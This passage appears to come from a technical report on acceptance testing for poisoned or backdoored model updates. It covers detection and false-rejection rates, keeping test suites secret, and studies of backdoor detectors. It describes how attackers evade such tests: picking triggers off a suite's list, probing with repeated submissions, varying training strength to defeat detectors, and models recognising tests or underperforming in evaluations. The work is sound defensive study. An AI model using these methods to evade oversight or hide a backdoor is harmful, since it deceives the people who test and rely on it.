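When the suite contained neither Lelle's second trigger, which was made of common English words, nor its close variants, the gap did not separate poisoned adapters from a clean one. Three poisoned adapters had gaps of 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, while a clean one had a gap of 2.9. Repeating the prompts would have produced the same numbers, because Lelle's adapters gave the same answer to a given prompt every time.

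Repetition helps when the model's answers vary. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ran safety prompts five times each on a Qwen model. Of the 4,923 prompts that produced no unsafe answer, 790 produced at least one when the test was extended to 150 runs. A weakly planted backdoor might likewise respond to its trigger only occasionally. Even so, the tester should report the number of different phrases separately from the number of runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that repeated attempts at one task cannot stand in for independent trials.

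The tester can estimate coverage by asking colleagues who haven't seen the suite to plant backdoors in test models. If the suite catches six of 20, the estimated detection rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 54%. Kaur recommends such positive controls because a clean result means little unless the tester knows how often the same procedure catches a bad model. These controls measure detection only for the kinds of triggers the colleagues chose, and a real attacker may choose others.

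### Combined errors and rare attacks

The update and the composed checkpoint each face two suites, which gives an honest contributor four chances to fail. If each test wrongly rejects 2% of clean submissions and the errors are independent, the combined false rejection rate is

$$1 - 0.98^4 \approx 7.8\%$$

If each of the four tests rejects 2% of clean submissions, the combined rejection rate ranges from 2%, when the same submissions fail all four, to 8%, when no submission fails more than one. The tester can keep the combined rate at or below 5% in every case by setting each test's rate to 1.25%. With the rule in *IDEA*, this requires at least 79 clean updates.

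Calibrating the four tests together is usually better. The tester runs all of them on the same clean updates, rescales the scores to make them comparable, and sets one threshold on the highest of the four. Khilar does this with the scanned layers, recalculating the highest score for each pair of clean models, so the calibration accounts for both the number of comparisons and the overlap between them.

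Requiring two failures before a rejection would cut the false rejection rate to about 0.2%, if the errors are independent. BaFFLe can require several votes because its clients all judge the same model, but the tests here check for different problems. An update with a diluted backdoor, for example, may fail only when the backdoor suite is run on the update alone, and a two-failure rule would then accept it.

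Even a low false rejection rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 updates are poisoned and the full procedure wrongly rejects 5% of clean ones:

| Detection rate | Poisoned updates rejected | Clean updates rejected | Rejections that are correct | Accepted updates that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 495 | 16.8% | 0% |
| 30% | 30 | 495 | 5.7% | 0.74% |

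Even if the tests detect every poisoned update, only about 17% of the rejected updates are poisoned, so a rejection is not enough to accuse a contributor. If the tests detect only 30% of poisoned updates, a pass gives little reassurance, because it lowers the risk that an update is poisoned only from 1% to 0.74%.

Whether that remaining risk is acceptable depends on how many times worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection. Kaur's rule is to accept only if the odds that the model is bad, multiplied by this ratio, are no more than 1. In the second row, the odds after a pass are 70 to 9,405. If a false acceptance is 100 times worse, the product is 0.74 and the owner can accept. If it is 1,000 times worse, the product is 7.4, and the tests would need to detect about 91% of poisoned updates before the owner could accept one that passes. The owner rarely knows the true share of poisoned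 updates, so it is worth repeating the calculation with several values.

### Retesting, human review and holding an update

Forcing every result into accept or reject wastes information when the result is borderline. The owner can add a third outcome, "hold", which keeps the update out of the model while the tester collects more evidence. Such a rule might look like this:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
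| The clean suite rules out a decline beyond the margin, and no phrase exceeds its threshold | Accept |
| The confidence interval on the clean suite includes the margin | Hold and test more clean items |
| A phrase exceeds its threshold for the first time | Hold and test the phrase on new carrier prompts |
| The clean suite shows a decline beyond the margin, or the phrase exceeds its threshold again | Reject |

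The highest of 40 phrase scores is probably high partly by luck. Retesting that phrase on new carriers helps show whether it is a real trigger, because a real trigger should still work on them, while a lucky score should fall.

Requiring an update to fail two tests before rejecting it can remove many false alarms, but only if the tests' errors are independent. In the example with perfect detection, a fresh test that also has a 5% false rejection rate would reject about 25 of the 495 clean updates that failed the first test. Around 80% of the remaining rejections would be correct. But if each test detects only 80% of poisoned updates, requiring two failures lowers the overall detection rate to 64%.

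Some false alarms will also recur however often the tester repeats the test. Clean models trained at an unusual learning rate would have kept failing Khilar's original test. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, looked for clean models with natural weaknesses that detectors could mistake for backdoors. In most rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean models were candidates for having such a weakness. In these cases the tester needs other evidence, such as a comparison with honest models trained in the same way.

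A human reviewer is most useful here. The reviewer can read the answers, try related phrases and check whether the base checkpoint reacts in the same way. A name for the suspected trigger makes this much easier. Khilar expects that an auditor given the word "ledger" could find the full phrase and confirm the backdoor within minutes. But reviewing all 595 rejections in the first row of the base-rate example would take nearly 300 hours at half an hour each, so an owner with many submissions needs the automatic retest first.

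The tester must also decide in advance when to stop. Adding clean items until the result happens to pass gives a harmful update several chances to get through, so *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* calls for a correction when testers look at the results repeatedly. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a bound that remains valid whenever the tester chooses to stop. It limits the probability that the next run will reveal a type of failure nobody has yet seen. The bound applies to the kinds of tasks the tester expects in use. If a secret trigger almost never occurs in those tasks, the bound can be very low while the backdoor remains in place. (Accepting repeated submissions from the same contributor creates a further problem, because each decision can reveal something about the suite.)

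A hold also needs a deadline, because the shared model keeps changing during training and an update held for several rounds no longer matches the current base checkpoint. If the deadline passes without a decision, the safest default is to reject the update and ask the contributor to train a new one on the current checkpoint.

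## How the suites are kept hidden

The error rates of an acceptance rule hold only if contributors have not trained their updates to pass the specific tests in the suites. The owner therefore has to control who sees the suites before a decision and what contributors can work out from decisions on their earlier updates.

### What can be secret, and from whom

| Secret | What a dishonest contributor could do with it |
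|---|---|
| Clean test items | Train on them, so that the update passes but does worse on everything else |
| Candidate triggers | Choose a trigger that is not on the list |
| The generator (the program or people producing the items) | Prepare for every kind of item it can produce |
| Thresholds | Make a change just small enough to pass |
| Scores | Compare several versions and keep the one that does best |
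| Time of testing | Submit honest updates only when a test is due |

Hiding the time of testing is useful only if the owner tests a sample of updates, as Gauntlet does. The other secrets matter for any acceptance test. The owner has to keep them from other contributors as well as the submitter, because another contributor may be an accomplice or the same person under a second name. Test items posted online may also end up in the training data of the next base checkpoint.

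A held-out test set is not necessarily secret. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) trained a small language model to predict what short programs print, then tested it on 889 held-out programs. The training code never opened the test file, but anyone could download it. This was good enough for an experiment in which nobody was trying to cheat, but it would not have stopped a dishonest contributor from getting the file.

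Items can also leak by accident. In another of Schröder's experiments, the model wrote its own practice tasks. Its instructions included the test questions as examples of what not to repeat. The model repeated them, and in one round most of the practice tasks were exact copies of test questions.

### A secret test set is safer than a secret method

Cryptographers have long assumed that an enemy knows everything about a system except the key. The same assumption suits acceptance testing, where the test items play the role of the key. The testing method spreads through papers, shared code and former employees, and the owner can't quickly invent another. If the items leak, the owner can write or generate new ones. If the method is public, outsiders can also look for mistakes in it.

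BaFFLe's clients caught most attacks even when the attacker knew the method, because the clients' data stayed private. Khilar's weight-based test has no secret items, so an attacker who knew the formula could defeat it.

The line between items and method is less clear for a backdoor suite. A contributor who knows that the suite covers citations and claims of authority can choose a trigger made of ordinary English words without seeing any phrase on the list, so hiding the exact phrases does not help much. The owner needs a suite broad enough that a contributor who knows its categories can still find few triggers it would miss, and no one has shown how to build such a suite for language models.

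### Testing on a sequestered server

The simplest way to hide a suite is to keep it on the tester's machine and have contributors send their submissions there. The TrojAI programme, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA funded to develop backdoor detectors, worked this way for several years. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the set-up in detail.

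Research teams submitted detectors to be tested on hidden AI models, about half of which had backdoors. This reverses the roles in an acceptance test, where the submitted model is tested on hidden suites. Each team uploaded its detector in a software container. A NIST server, which accepted no incoming connections, checked for new submissions about every ten minutes and collected them. It ran each detector on the hidden models in a virtual machine with no network connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. NIST did not send the models to the teams because people might have inspected them by hand, and the programme was meant to develop automatic detectors.

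Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, or about 60 times a month. They could therefore adjust a detector, check whether its score improved and adjust it again, which Reese and colleagues compare to gradient ascent by hand. To check for this, NIST kept a separate holdout set of models that did not count towards the public scores. A detector adapted to the test set should have scored much higher on that set than on the holdout set.

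Reese and colleagues made this comparison for an image-classification round with 288 test models and 288 holdout models. Some detectors did much better on the public training models than on either hidden set, so they had overfitted to the training models. But they did not do significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so there was no sign that the teams had learned much about the test models from their scores. The teams were researchers trying to build good detectors, so the result is weak evidence of what a determined cheat could learn. The programme's list of datasets includes no holdout set for the language-model rounds.

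A sequestered server requires trust in its operator, who can read every item and could favour someone they know. The server also has to return some output. NIST gave each team logs and plots as well as scores, because the teams needed them to fix their software. An acceptance server can return less, since it can run a set of weights with its own code.

### Private data and fresh items

BaFFLe and CHORUS test on participants' private data, so a leak from one participant exposes only a small part of the suite. But because the data is private, nobody else can check a participant's vote.

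The tester can also assemble the suite after the contributor submits the update, either by sampling items from a large pool, as Gauntlet does with its random batches, or by generating new ones. A contributor cannot train on items that do not exist yet, but they can train on everything the generator is likely to produce. For example, if the generator fills 25 templates with random values, a contributor who knows the templates can learn all 25.

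Schröder's results show why it is worth writing new items. Schröder used the same 889-program exam for several series of experiments and planned each series after seeing the total scores from the one before. In the last series, four versions of the model went from 12 correct answers to between 92 and 131 after one round of training. Schröder then generated a new exam of 2,340 programs from 78 templates. On this exam, the average score rose only from 8.3% to 8.7% after the same round of training, which could easily have been chance.

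Most of the gain on the old exam came from how Schröder chose its questions. The untrained model had got them wrong, so almost any change to the model could only raise the score. A clean suite built from the base checkpoint's past mistakes would have the same problem. The checkpoint would already answer few questions correctly, so a harmful update could barely lower the score.

### Committing to the update and the suite

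Fresh items help only if the contributor can't change the update after seeing them. PoCQ, the decentralised system by Abed and colleagues, enforces this with a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does. Each contributor first publishes a signed hash of their update. Once the deadline has passed, contributors send their updates to their validators, who check them against the hashes, so nobody can adjust an update to fit the honest ones submitted in the same round.

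PoCQ does not run behavioural tests, so an acceptance test could reuse only its order of events. The way PoCQ assigns validators would need to change. It uses public information from the previous round, so contributors can work out who will judge them before they commit. If those validators held private test data, an attacker would know whose data to prepare for.

The tester can make a commitment too, which protects the contributor from a suite designed to fail them. One way to combine the two commitments is as follows:

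1. The tester chooses a long random number $r$ and publishes its hash.
2. The contributor publishes $h$, the hash of the update.
3. The tester calculates a seed from both and uses it to generate the suite:

$$s = \mathrm{Hash}(r, h)$$

4. The contributor sends the update. The tester checks it against $h$ and runs the suite.
5. After the decision, the tester reveals $r$, and anyone who has the generator can recreate the suite.

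The contributor cannot predict the test items without $r$, and the tester cannot choose them to suit the update because $r$ predates it. Revealing $r$ exposes the suite, so the tester needs a new $r$ for every submission.

For a suite written by hand, the tester can publish a hash of the whole file and release the file later. The file should include a long random string, because otherwise a contributor who guessed the suite's contents could confirm the guess by hashing them. If the tester hashes each item separately, with its own random string, they can later reveal one item without exposing the rest.

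A commitment proves only that the tester did not change the suite. The suite may still be poor, and the tester may still have reported the wrong result.

### Attested hardware and cryptographic proofs

Special hardware can help when the party with the model and the party with the suite do not trust each other. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an area of encrypted memory that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, of exactly which program is running.

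*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses these two features to test a secret model on a secret suite. The enclave starts from a published program and creates an encryption key. Both parties check the attestation, then encrypt their files so that only the enclave can open them. The enclave then runs the suite and releases a single overall result and a signed record with hashes of the model, the test code and the data. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested, which would catch an owner who tested one checkpoint and deployed another.

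The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors, because its enclaves did not support graphics processors. This made it slow and expensive:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor without enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics processor without enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

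The example backdoor suite with 40 phrases needed 12,100 runs. At 200 tokens per run, it would take about 15 days and $140 in this enclave, compared with a little over three hours and $3 on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

Such enclaves are now in use. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, inside an enclave with an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. The project also tested the model on private prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in that country. The same arrangement could run a backdoor suite, although neither of these prompt sets was one.

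All this depends on trusting the company that makes the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties could run the test on several makers' chips and choose which result to trust. But breaking any one of those chips would expose the suite, so each additional chip increases the risk of a leak.

In an ordinary acceptance test, the owner has both the update and the suite, so an enclave adds little secrecy. An enclave is more useful if an outside body holds the suite and won't show it to the owner, or if a contributor won't hand over the weights before the owner accepts them.

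Zero-knowledge proofs, which do not require trusted hardware, let someone prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret inputs. They do not yet solve this problem. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) keeps the model's weights secret but makes the test text public, whereas a hidden suite needs the text to be secret. *ZKP-FedEval*, by Commey, Appiah and colleagues (2025), comes closer because its clients prove that a shared model's loss on their private data is below a threshold, without revealing the loss. The experiments used small networks that recognise handwritten digits or physical activities. The proof covers only the calculation, so a dishonest client could still choose data that gives the result they want.

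### What each decision gives away

Even if nobody ever sees an item, contributors can learn about the suite by submitting repeatedly. Suppose 100 updates all produce models with a true accuracy of 50% on yes-or-no questions, and the tester scores each one on the same 1,000 items. A single score has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, but the best of the 100 will be about 4 points too high on average. In general, the average error from picking the best of $k$ submissions on $n$ items is at most

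$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2n}}$$

For $k = 100$ and $n = 1{,}000$ this is 0.048, so the owner should allow for an error of roughly five points. The error is smaller for better models, about 2.4 points if the true accuracy is 90%. In a paired comparison where 5% of the answers change, it is about 1.8 points, which is still most of a 2-point margin.

These figures assume that the contributor keeps only the best submission. Someone who combines the information from all 100 scores can inflate the score further. In the yes-or-no example, they could reach about 60% on the hidden items while their true accuracy stayed at 50%.

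In 2015, Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed a defence called the reusable holdout. The tester scores each submission on both a public set and the hidden one. If the two scores are close, the tester reports the public score, so the contributor learns only that they agree. If they are far apart, the tester reports the hidden score with some random noise, and stops using the hidden set after a fixed number of such reports. Suppose scores within 2 points of each other count as close. An update that scores 91.0% on the public set and 90.4% on the hidden set gets a reported score of 91.0%. One that scores 97.0% and 90.4% gets a reported score near 90.4%.

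The Ladder mechanism, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt published in the same year, needs no public set. It reports a new score only if the submission beats the contributor's previous best by a fixed step, and it rounds the score to the nearest multiple of that step. If the previous best is 90.0% and the step is 1 point, the mechanism reports 90.0% for a submission that scores 90.6%, and 91.0% for one that scores 91.3%. This hides small gains that come from luck, so the contributor cannot build on them.

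Both methods protect an average over many items, which suits a clean suite. They don't do much for a backdoor suite, where a single accept or reject can tell an attacker whether a trigger is safe to use. If the suite catches 90% of triggers and an attacker tries ten unrelated ones, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

If the tests detect each backdoored update with 99% probability, independently of the others, an attacker who submits ten still has a nearly 10% chance of getting at least one accepted. Giving less detailed feedback would not lower this chance, because the attacker needs only one acceptance, so the owner has to limit the number of attempts.

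### Limits, rotation and single-use tests

A waiting period like TrojAI's slows an attacker but does not limit the total number of attempts. A cap on the total works only if contributors can't return under new names. TrojAI asked every team to name a contact at its institution so that NIST could trace suspicious software. An owner could use the same requirement to enforce a cap, but an open training run has no such check.

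The owner can also make the clean suite larger, but by the formula it would need about 23,000 items to keep the error caused by picking the best of 100 submissions below 1 point.

Giving contributors less feedback helps protect a clean suite. Schröder's examiner, a separate program that held the exam, returned totals but never the questions or the grades for individual questions. An acceptance server could return only its decision, and announce decisions in batches to make it harder for contributors to run one experiment after another. However, honest contributors would then learn less about how to fix a rejected update.

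Rotating the test items limits how long leaked information stays useful. The tester retires items after a certain number of decisions and replaces them with new ones. Thresholds set on the old items may not suit the new ones, so the tester must run each new version of the suite on the clean calibration updates before using it. Retired items can go into a public practice set.

The strictest policy is to use each suite once. Schröder came close to this with a model of 8 billion parameters that had learned to repair faulty software from a larger model's successful attempts. Before any tests, Schröder set aside 46 groups of related repair tasks and wrote down the rule for deciding whether training had helped. On a separate development set, also with 46 groups, the chosen version beat the untrained model on 22 and lost on 11 ($p = 0.040$). On the reserved set, it won 18 and lost 12 ($p = 0.18$),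 so it failed the test. Schröder concludes that part of the earlier margin came from choosing the version on the development set.

An owner who had relied on the development result would have accepted a claim that the reserved set did not confirm. The training may still have helped, because a real but modest improvement could easily miss the cut-off with so few groups. Earlier pilots had also tested other versions on tasks from 23 of the 46 groups, so the reserved set was not completely fresh.

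Using each test item only once is practical for a major release, but not for a training run that accepts 15 updates every round. Such a run can realistically get enough new items only from a generator or a large private pool.

### When a contributor disputes a rejection

A contributor who cannot see the suite has to trust the tester's decision to reject an update, and the tester may be biased or mistaken. While preparing one of the experiments, Schröder found that most of the failed answers on a set of test questions contained exactly the right output, but inside a code block that the grading program did not read. A contributor who saw only the score could not have found this error.

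Signing the decision does not solve the problem. Schröder's examiner signed its results with a secret key, which stopped the model's training program from forging them. But readers cannot check the signatures without that key, and the examiner belonged to the people who ran the experiment. A public-key signature would let anyone confirm who issued a result, but not whether it was correct.

PoCQ lets a rejected contributor challenge the vote on their update. The validator must disclose the data behind the vote so that others can repeat the calculation, and failing to respond counts against the validator. A contributor whose challenge fails loses reputation, which discourages pointless disputes. Disclosure is easier for PoCQ than for a hidden suite because the evidence consists of other contributors' updates, so the validator has no test items to protect.

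A tester with a backdoor suite could still reveal just the phrase that caused the rejection. An honest contributor could then try it on the update and look for an innocent explanation. An attacker who planted the phrase would learn only that it was in the suite, which they could probably already infer from the rejection. If the tester hashed each item separately beforehand, the contributor could also confirm that the phrase was part of the original suite.

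No single item explains the result on a clean suite, so the tester would have to reveal many items to explain it. Instead, someone both sides trust could repeat the test in private. An enclave's signed record would also show that the agreed suite ran on the right update, which may be the best reason to use an enclave when secrecy alone does not require one.

### Whether a model can recognise a test

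Even if the tester hides a suite from every person involved, the model has to read each item. If the items look different from ordinary inputs, a model could behave well only during the test. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations as a known problem for audits.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues studied how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Newer models may well do better.

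A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it, and these were general-purpose models without planted backdoors. A poisoned update might not need a general ability to recognise tests. If every item in a suite has the same unusual layout, training could teach even a small model to behave normally whenever it sees that layout. Schröder saw a harmless version of this, in which much of a model's apparent progress disappeared when the questions came in a neutral format, because the model had mostly adapted to the experiment's question format.

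The tester can make the suites harder for a model to recognize by taking carrier prompts from real traffic and using the same system instructions, tools and message lengths as the deployed application. Dates should match too, because one of the backdoors in the experiments with Microsoft's scanner depended on the year in the prompt. The tester can check the match by training a simple classifier to separate suite items from real messages. If the classifier does much better than chance, a model could probably learn to tell them apart too.

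## Detection rates against different poisoning attacks

A test that rejects every update has a detection rate of 100%, so a detection rate is useful only alongside the false rejection rate at the same threshold. Whether two published rates are comparable also depends on a few other details.

### What makes two rates comparable

A detection rate is more precise when it is measured on more poisoned models. A detector that catches nine of ten and one that catches 90 of 100 both have a rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to nearly 100% for the first and from 82% to 95% for the second. The models also need to differ from each other, because repeated tests of the same backdoor provide little evidence about how well the detector catches other attacks.

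The tester's access can affect detection rates even more. Some testers see only a model's answers, while others also have its weights, its training data, a trusted clean model for comparison, or a list of phrases that happens to include the trigger.

Researchers also define detection differently. Some may count a model as caught if the detector flags it, others only if the detector identifies the exact trigger, and others may count each update in each training round. Finally, a detection rate measured on attackers who ignored the test can fall sharply once an attacker adapts to it.

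Most published detection rates are for whole models. Researchers plant backdoors in some models, train others cleanly, and count how many of each the detector flags. None of the studies in this section tested both the update and the composed checkpoint on a clean suite and a backdoor suite and then applied a fixed acceptance rule, so their rates cover only parts of the procedure.

### Fixed triggers in language models

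In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, producing about 800 backdoored models. The backdoors had four aims: to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, to make it label harmful messages as safe, to give its answers a strongly negative tone, and to make it speak badly of one famous person. The triggers included the word "pls", a longer phrase, a set of names for one politician and a style of slang.

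The tester in this benchmark must find the planted trigger. The tester has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

The simplest method, a token look-up, worked best. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, put each candidate into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate (ASR). This takes about 3.6 million runs per model, roughly 300 times as many as the example suite with 40 phrases needs. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, aim and trigger type, and in the top three in 17.

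Methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it. One of them, greedy coordinate gradient, repeatedly swaps tokens at the end of a prompt to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Many odd strings of text have this effect, whether or not the model has a backdoor. The search stops at one of these general-purpose jailbreaks because its objective doesn't favour the planted trigger. A look-up avoids this problem by trying every candidate on a list and comparing the results.

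However, Hughes and colleagues put the trigger on the list themselves and placed each candidate where the trigger had been during training, two advantages that a real tester would lack. If a model had a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a random 24,000 would include any particular token only about 19% of the time. A tester could try the whole vocabulary, about five times as many candidates, but would still miss triggers that need several tokens together. The 14 first places therefore show how well the method identifies a trigger that is already on the list, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

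The 14 failures also need interpreting, because not every backdoor worked. The most effective backdoor for giving answers a negative tone succeeded on 83% of triggered prompts in the smallest model, but only 5% in OLMo 3 7B and 8% in Llama 3.3 70B. A test is unlikely to detect a trigger that has almost no effect, and accepting a model with such a trigger would do its owner little harm.

Some effective triggers were hard to find because other tokens worked nearly as well. In one version of Llama 3.1 8B, half of the random tokens made the model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. In a version of Qwen3 4B that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also changed the label, so the ranking was uninformative. In another version of Qwen3 4B, the trigger ranked 345th.

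An acceptance test could still reject these models, even if the tester doesn't know the trigger. If almost any added word makes a model comply with harmful requests, the random control phrases in the backdoor suite will too, and the tester can check whether the base checkpoint reacts the same way. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point, that a broadly jailbreakable model is itself anomalous.

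To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they also measured how each candidate affects the link between a model's input and the weights behind its refusals. They call the strength of this link $\sigma_1$ and compare its value with and without the candidate $c$:

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}$$

If the value falls from 10 to 2, the ratio $\rho$ is 0.2. A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, so its ratio is low, while most jailbreaks leave the ratio closer to 1. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the description of the method gives a cut-off of 0.70, so it is unclear how well either value would work on new models.

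Triggers based on meaning were easier to set off than intended. One backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B responded to names for Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, with an attack success rate of up to 97%. A tester whose list included almost any prominent American politician would have found it. The backdoor aimed at a famous person is harder to find because it activates when that person is the subject of conversation. According to Hughes and colleagues, a search over tokens cannot find it unless the tester already suspects that person.

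Hughes and colleagues found one possible sign of tampering on ordinary tests. Across four standard benchmarks, the backdoored models' average accuracy stayed within about 2.5 points of that of comparable clean models. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, some scores differed by up to 10 points. Backdoors that stopped refusals lowered the score, and those that changed the model's tone or its treatment of a person raised it. A tester who checks the clean suite only for declines would miss the second group, so they should also investigate unexplained gains. Hughes and colleagues do not give a false rejection rate for this sign or for the look-up, so it is unknown how many honest updates would show a shift of this size.

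They also trained some backdoored models to stay close to the original on inputs without the trigger, which should hide side effects from a clean suite. This extra training often weakened the backdoor. Backdoors against refusals had an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 9% with it, compared with 39% without it. Backdoors that changed the model's tone survived better, with an average ASR of 68% excluding the largest model tried, which lost about half its general ability. No detection rate was reported for these hidden backdoors.

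### What the TrojAI programme found

Gradient-based search did much better in the TrojAI programme, where NIST tested detectors on hidden models. Reese and colleagues divide the detectors into two main groups. Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical anomalies without running the model. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspected behaviour to an input that produces it. They call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models grew.

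The difference between these results and those in *ToxScreen* may come partly from scoring. A TrojAI detector had to determine whether a model was poisoned, and finding a substitute for the trigger can be enough for that, but *ToxScreen* counts only the planted trigger. Many of the TrojAI models were also classifiers, which have few possible wrong answers, whereas a large language model can misbehave in far more ways and in response to far more inputs.

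Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models for which the tester had reference models. It performed worse on large models, where the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant, so Khilar's perfect results on small models may not hold for larger ones. Detection methods also transferred poorly between domains, and teams had to do substantial extra work to adapt an image detector to text. Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional detection computationally infeasible for today's large language models.

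An independent test gives some idea of detection rates on the programme's language classifiers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) ran three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from the ninth round, half of them backdoored. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion. The third, a meta classifier, learns to recognise backdoored models from the minimum, maximum, median, mean and spread of each layer's weights.

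| Detector | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% |
| Meta classifier | 69% | 0% |

PICCOLO's rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 89%. This is one of the few results based on a reasonable number of both clean and poisoned models, but those models were small classifiers, which differ a lot from the language models that people now adapt and share.

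### Unusually weak and strong poisoning

Yan and colleagues suspected that such benchmarks make detection look easier than it is. Benchmark builders usually train the backdoored models with standard settings, but an attacker can choose others. The researchers compared backdoors from standard training with backdoors from much weaker or much stronger training on the poisoned data. The table shows some of the detection rates. The first two models were trained to recognise hate speech, with a sentence as the trigger. Llama 3.2 1B was trained to classify film reviews, with a single word as the trigger.

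| Model and detector | Standard | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, DBS | 44% | 21% | 47% |
| RoBERTa-Large, PICCOLO | 62% | 37% | 57% |
| RoBERTa-Large, meta classifier | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Electra-Base, DBS | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| Electra-Base, PICCOLO | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Electra-Base, meta classifier | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, meta classifier | 77% | 17% | 7% |

These attackers only had to change the intensity of training, without studying a particular detector. The change hardly affected accuracy on clean text. The Electra models, for example, scored 95% or 96% in all three cases, so a clean suite would not have distinguished them.

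A trigger inversion method looks for text that gives the attacker's answer a low loss, and weak and strong training cause different problems for it. In one case that Yan and colleagues examined, the real trigger had a loss of about 0.6 after standard training and 5.0 after weak training, so a detector that reached the trigger in the weakly trained model would probably not have recognised it. After strong training, the loss changed very little over a wide area around the trigger, so the search had almost no gradient to follow.

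The meta classifier failed on strongly trained models because it had learned from 100 models trained with ordinary settings, and strong training moved the weights far outside that range. Yan and colleagues suggest that adding strongly trained models to its training examples might help. Khilar ran into a similar mismatch with clean models trained at a low learning rate, but it caused false rejections rather than missed attacks.

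Weak backdoors are hard to catch with these detectors, but not with a backdoor suite that contains the trigger phrase. In the main experiments with RoBERTa-Base, the weak backdoors still worked on at least 74% of triggered inputs. At that rate, a tester who put the trigger in 60 carrier prompts would have seen about 44 failures.

Strong training could be a bigger problem for the suite. Yan and colleagues expect it to make the model respond only to the exact trigger, and a tester who doesn't know that trigger relies on near-variants. Lelle's adapters seemed to behave the opposite way, since more phrases activated the backdoor after training with more poisoned examples. But Lelle added examples, while Yan and colleagues kept the share of poisoned examples the same and trained longer and harder. A tester should plant backdoors of both kinds when estimating a suite's coverage.

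Yan and colleagues report detection rates for the three kinds of training, but not the matching false rejection rates or the number of models tested in each setting. The fall from 77% to 7% is still large enough to take seriously, but smaller differences in the table may be noise.

### Semantic triggers in image models

The detectors described so far look for a trigger with a fixed form. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, the trigger is a whole category of images. For example, a model that recognises animals and vehicles might label every picture of fruit or vegetables as a horse. The researchers imagine a consumer protection authority that secretly orders a model from a training company and checks the model it receives.

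The authority supplies the training data and knows how the company is supposed to train the model. It uses the same data and method to train 14 clean and 14 poisoned models of its own, with backdoors of its own choosing. Then it measures how far the company's model $\theta$ is from each clean model $\theta_i$ and takes the median:

$$s(\theta) = \text{median of } d(\theta, \theta_i)$$

A high score suggests a backdoor. To calculate the distance $d$, the authority gives both models the same images and compares the raw scores they assign to each class. Suppose one model scores an image 8 for car, 2 for truck and 0 for bird, and the other scores it 8, 5 and 0. Both answer "car", so their error rates would not differ, but the cosine distance between their scores is about 0.05. The authority uses the standard deviation of these distances across all the images.

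This method can detect a semantic backdoor using only ordinary images. The study reports only $J$, the detection rate minus the false rejection rate. For ordinarily trained models, $J$ was 0.86 on both main datasets when the authority used ordinary test images. With 14 clean and 14 poisoned models, that means two mistakes, so the detection rate was between 86% (if both were missed backdoors) and 100% (if both were false rejections, a false rejection rate of 14%).

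The result improved when the authority ordered adversarial training, in which the model learns from images slightly altered to fool it. With a moderate amount of alteration, $J$ was 1.00 on both datasets, meaning the method made no mistakes on 28 models. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound was 0.80. Without adversarial training, ordinary test images gave a $J$ of only 0.50 on a face recognition dataset.

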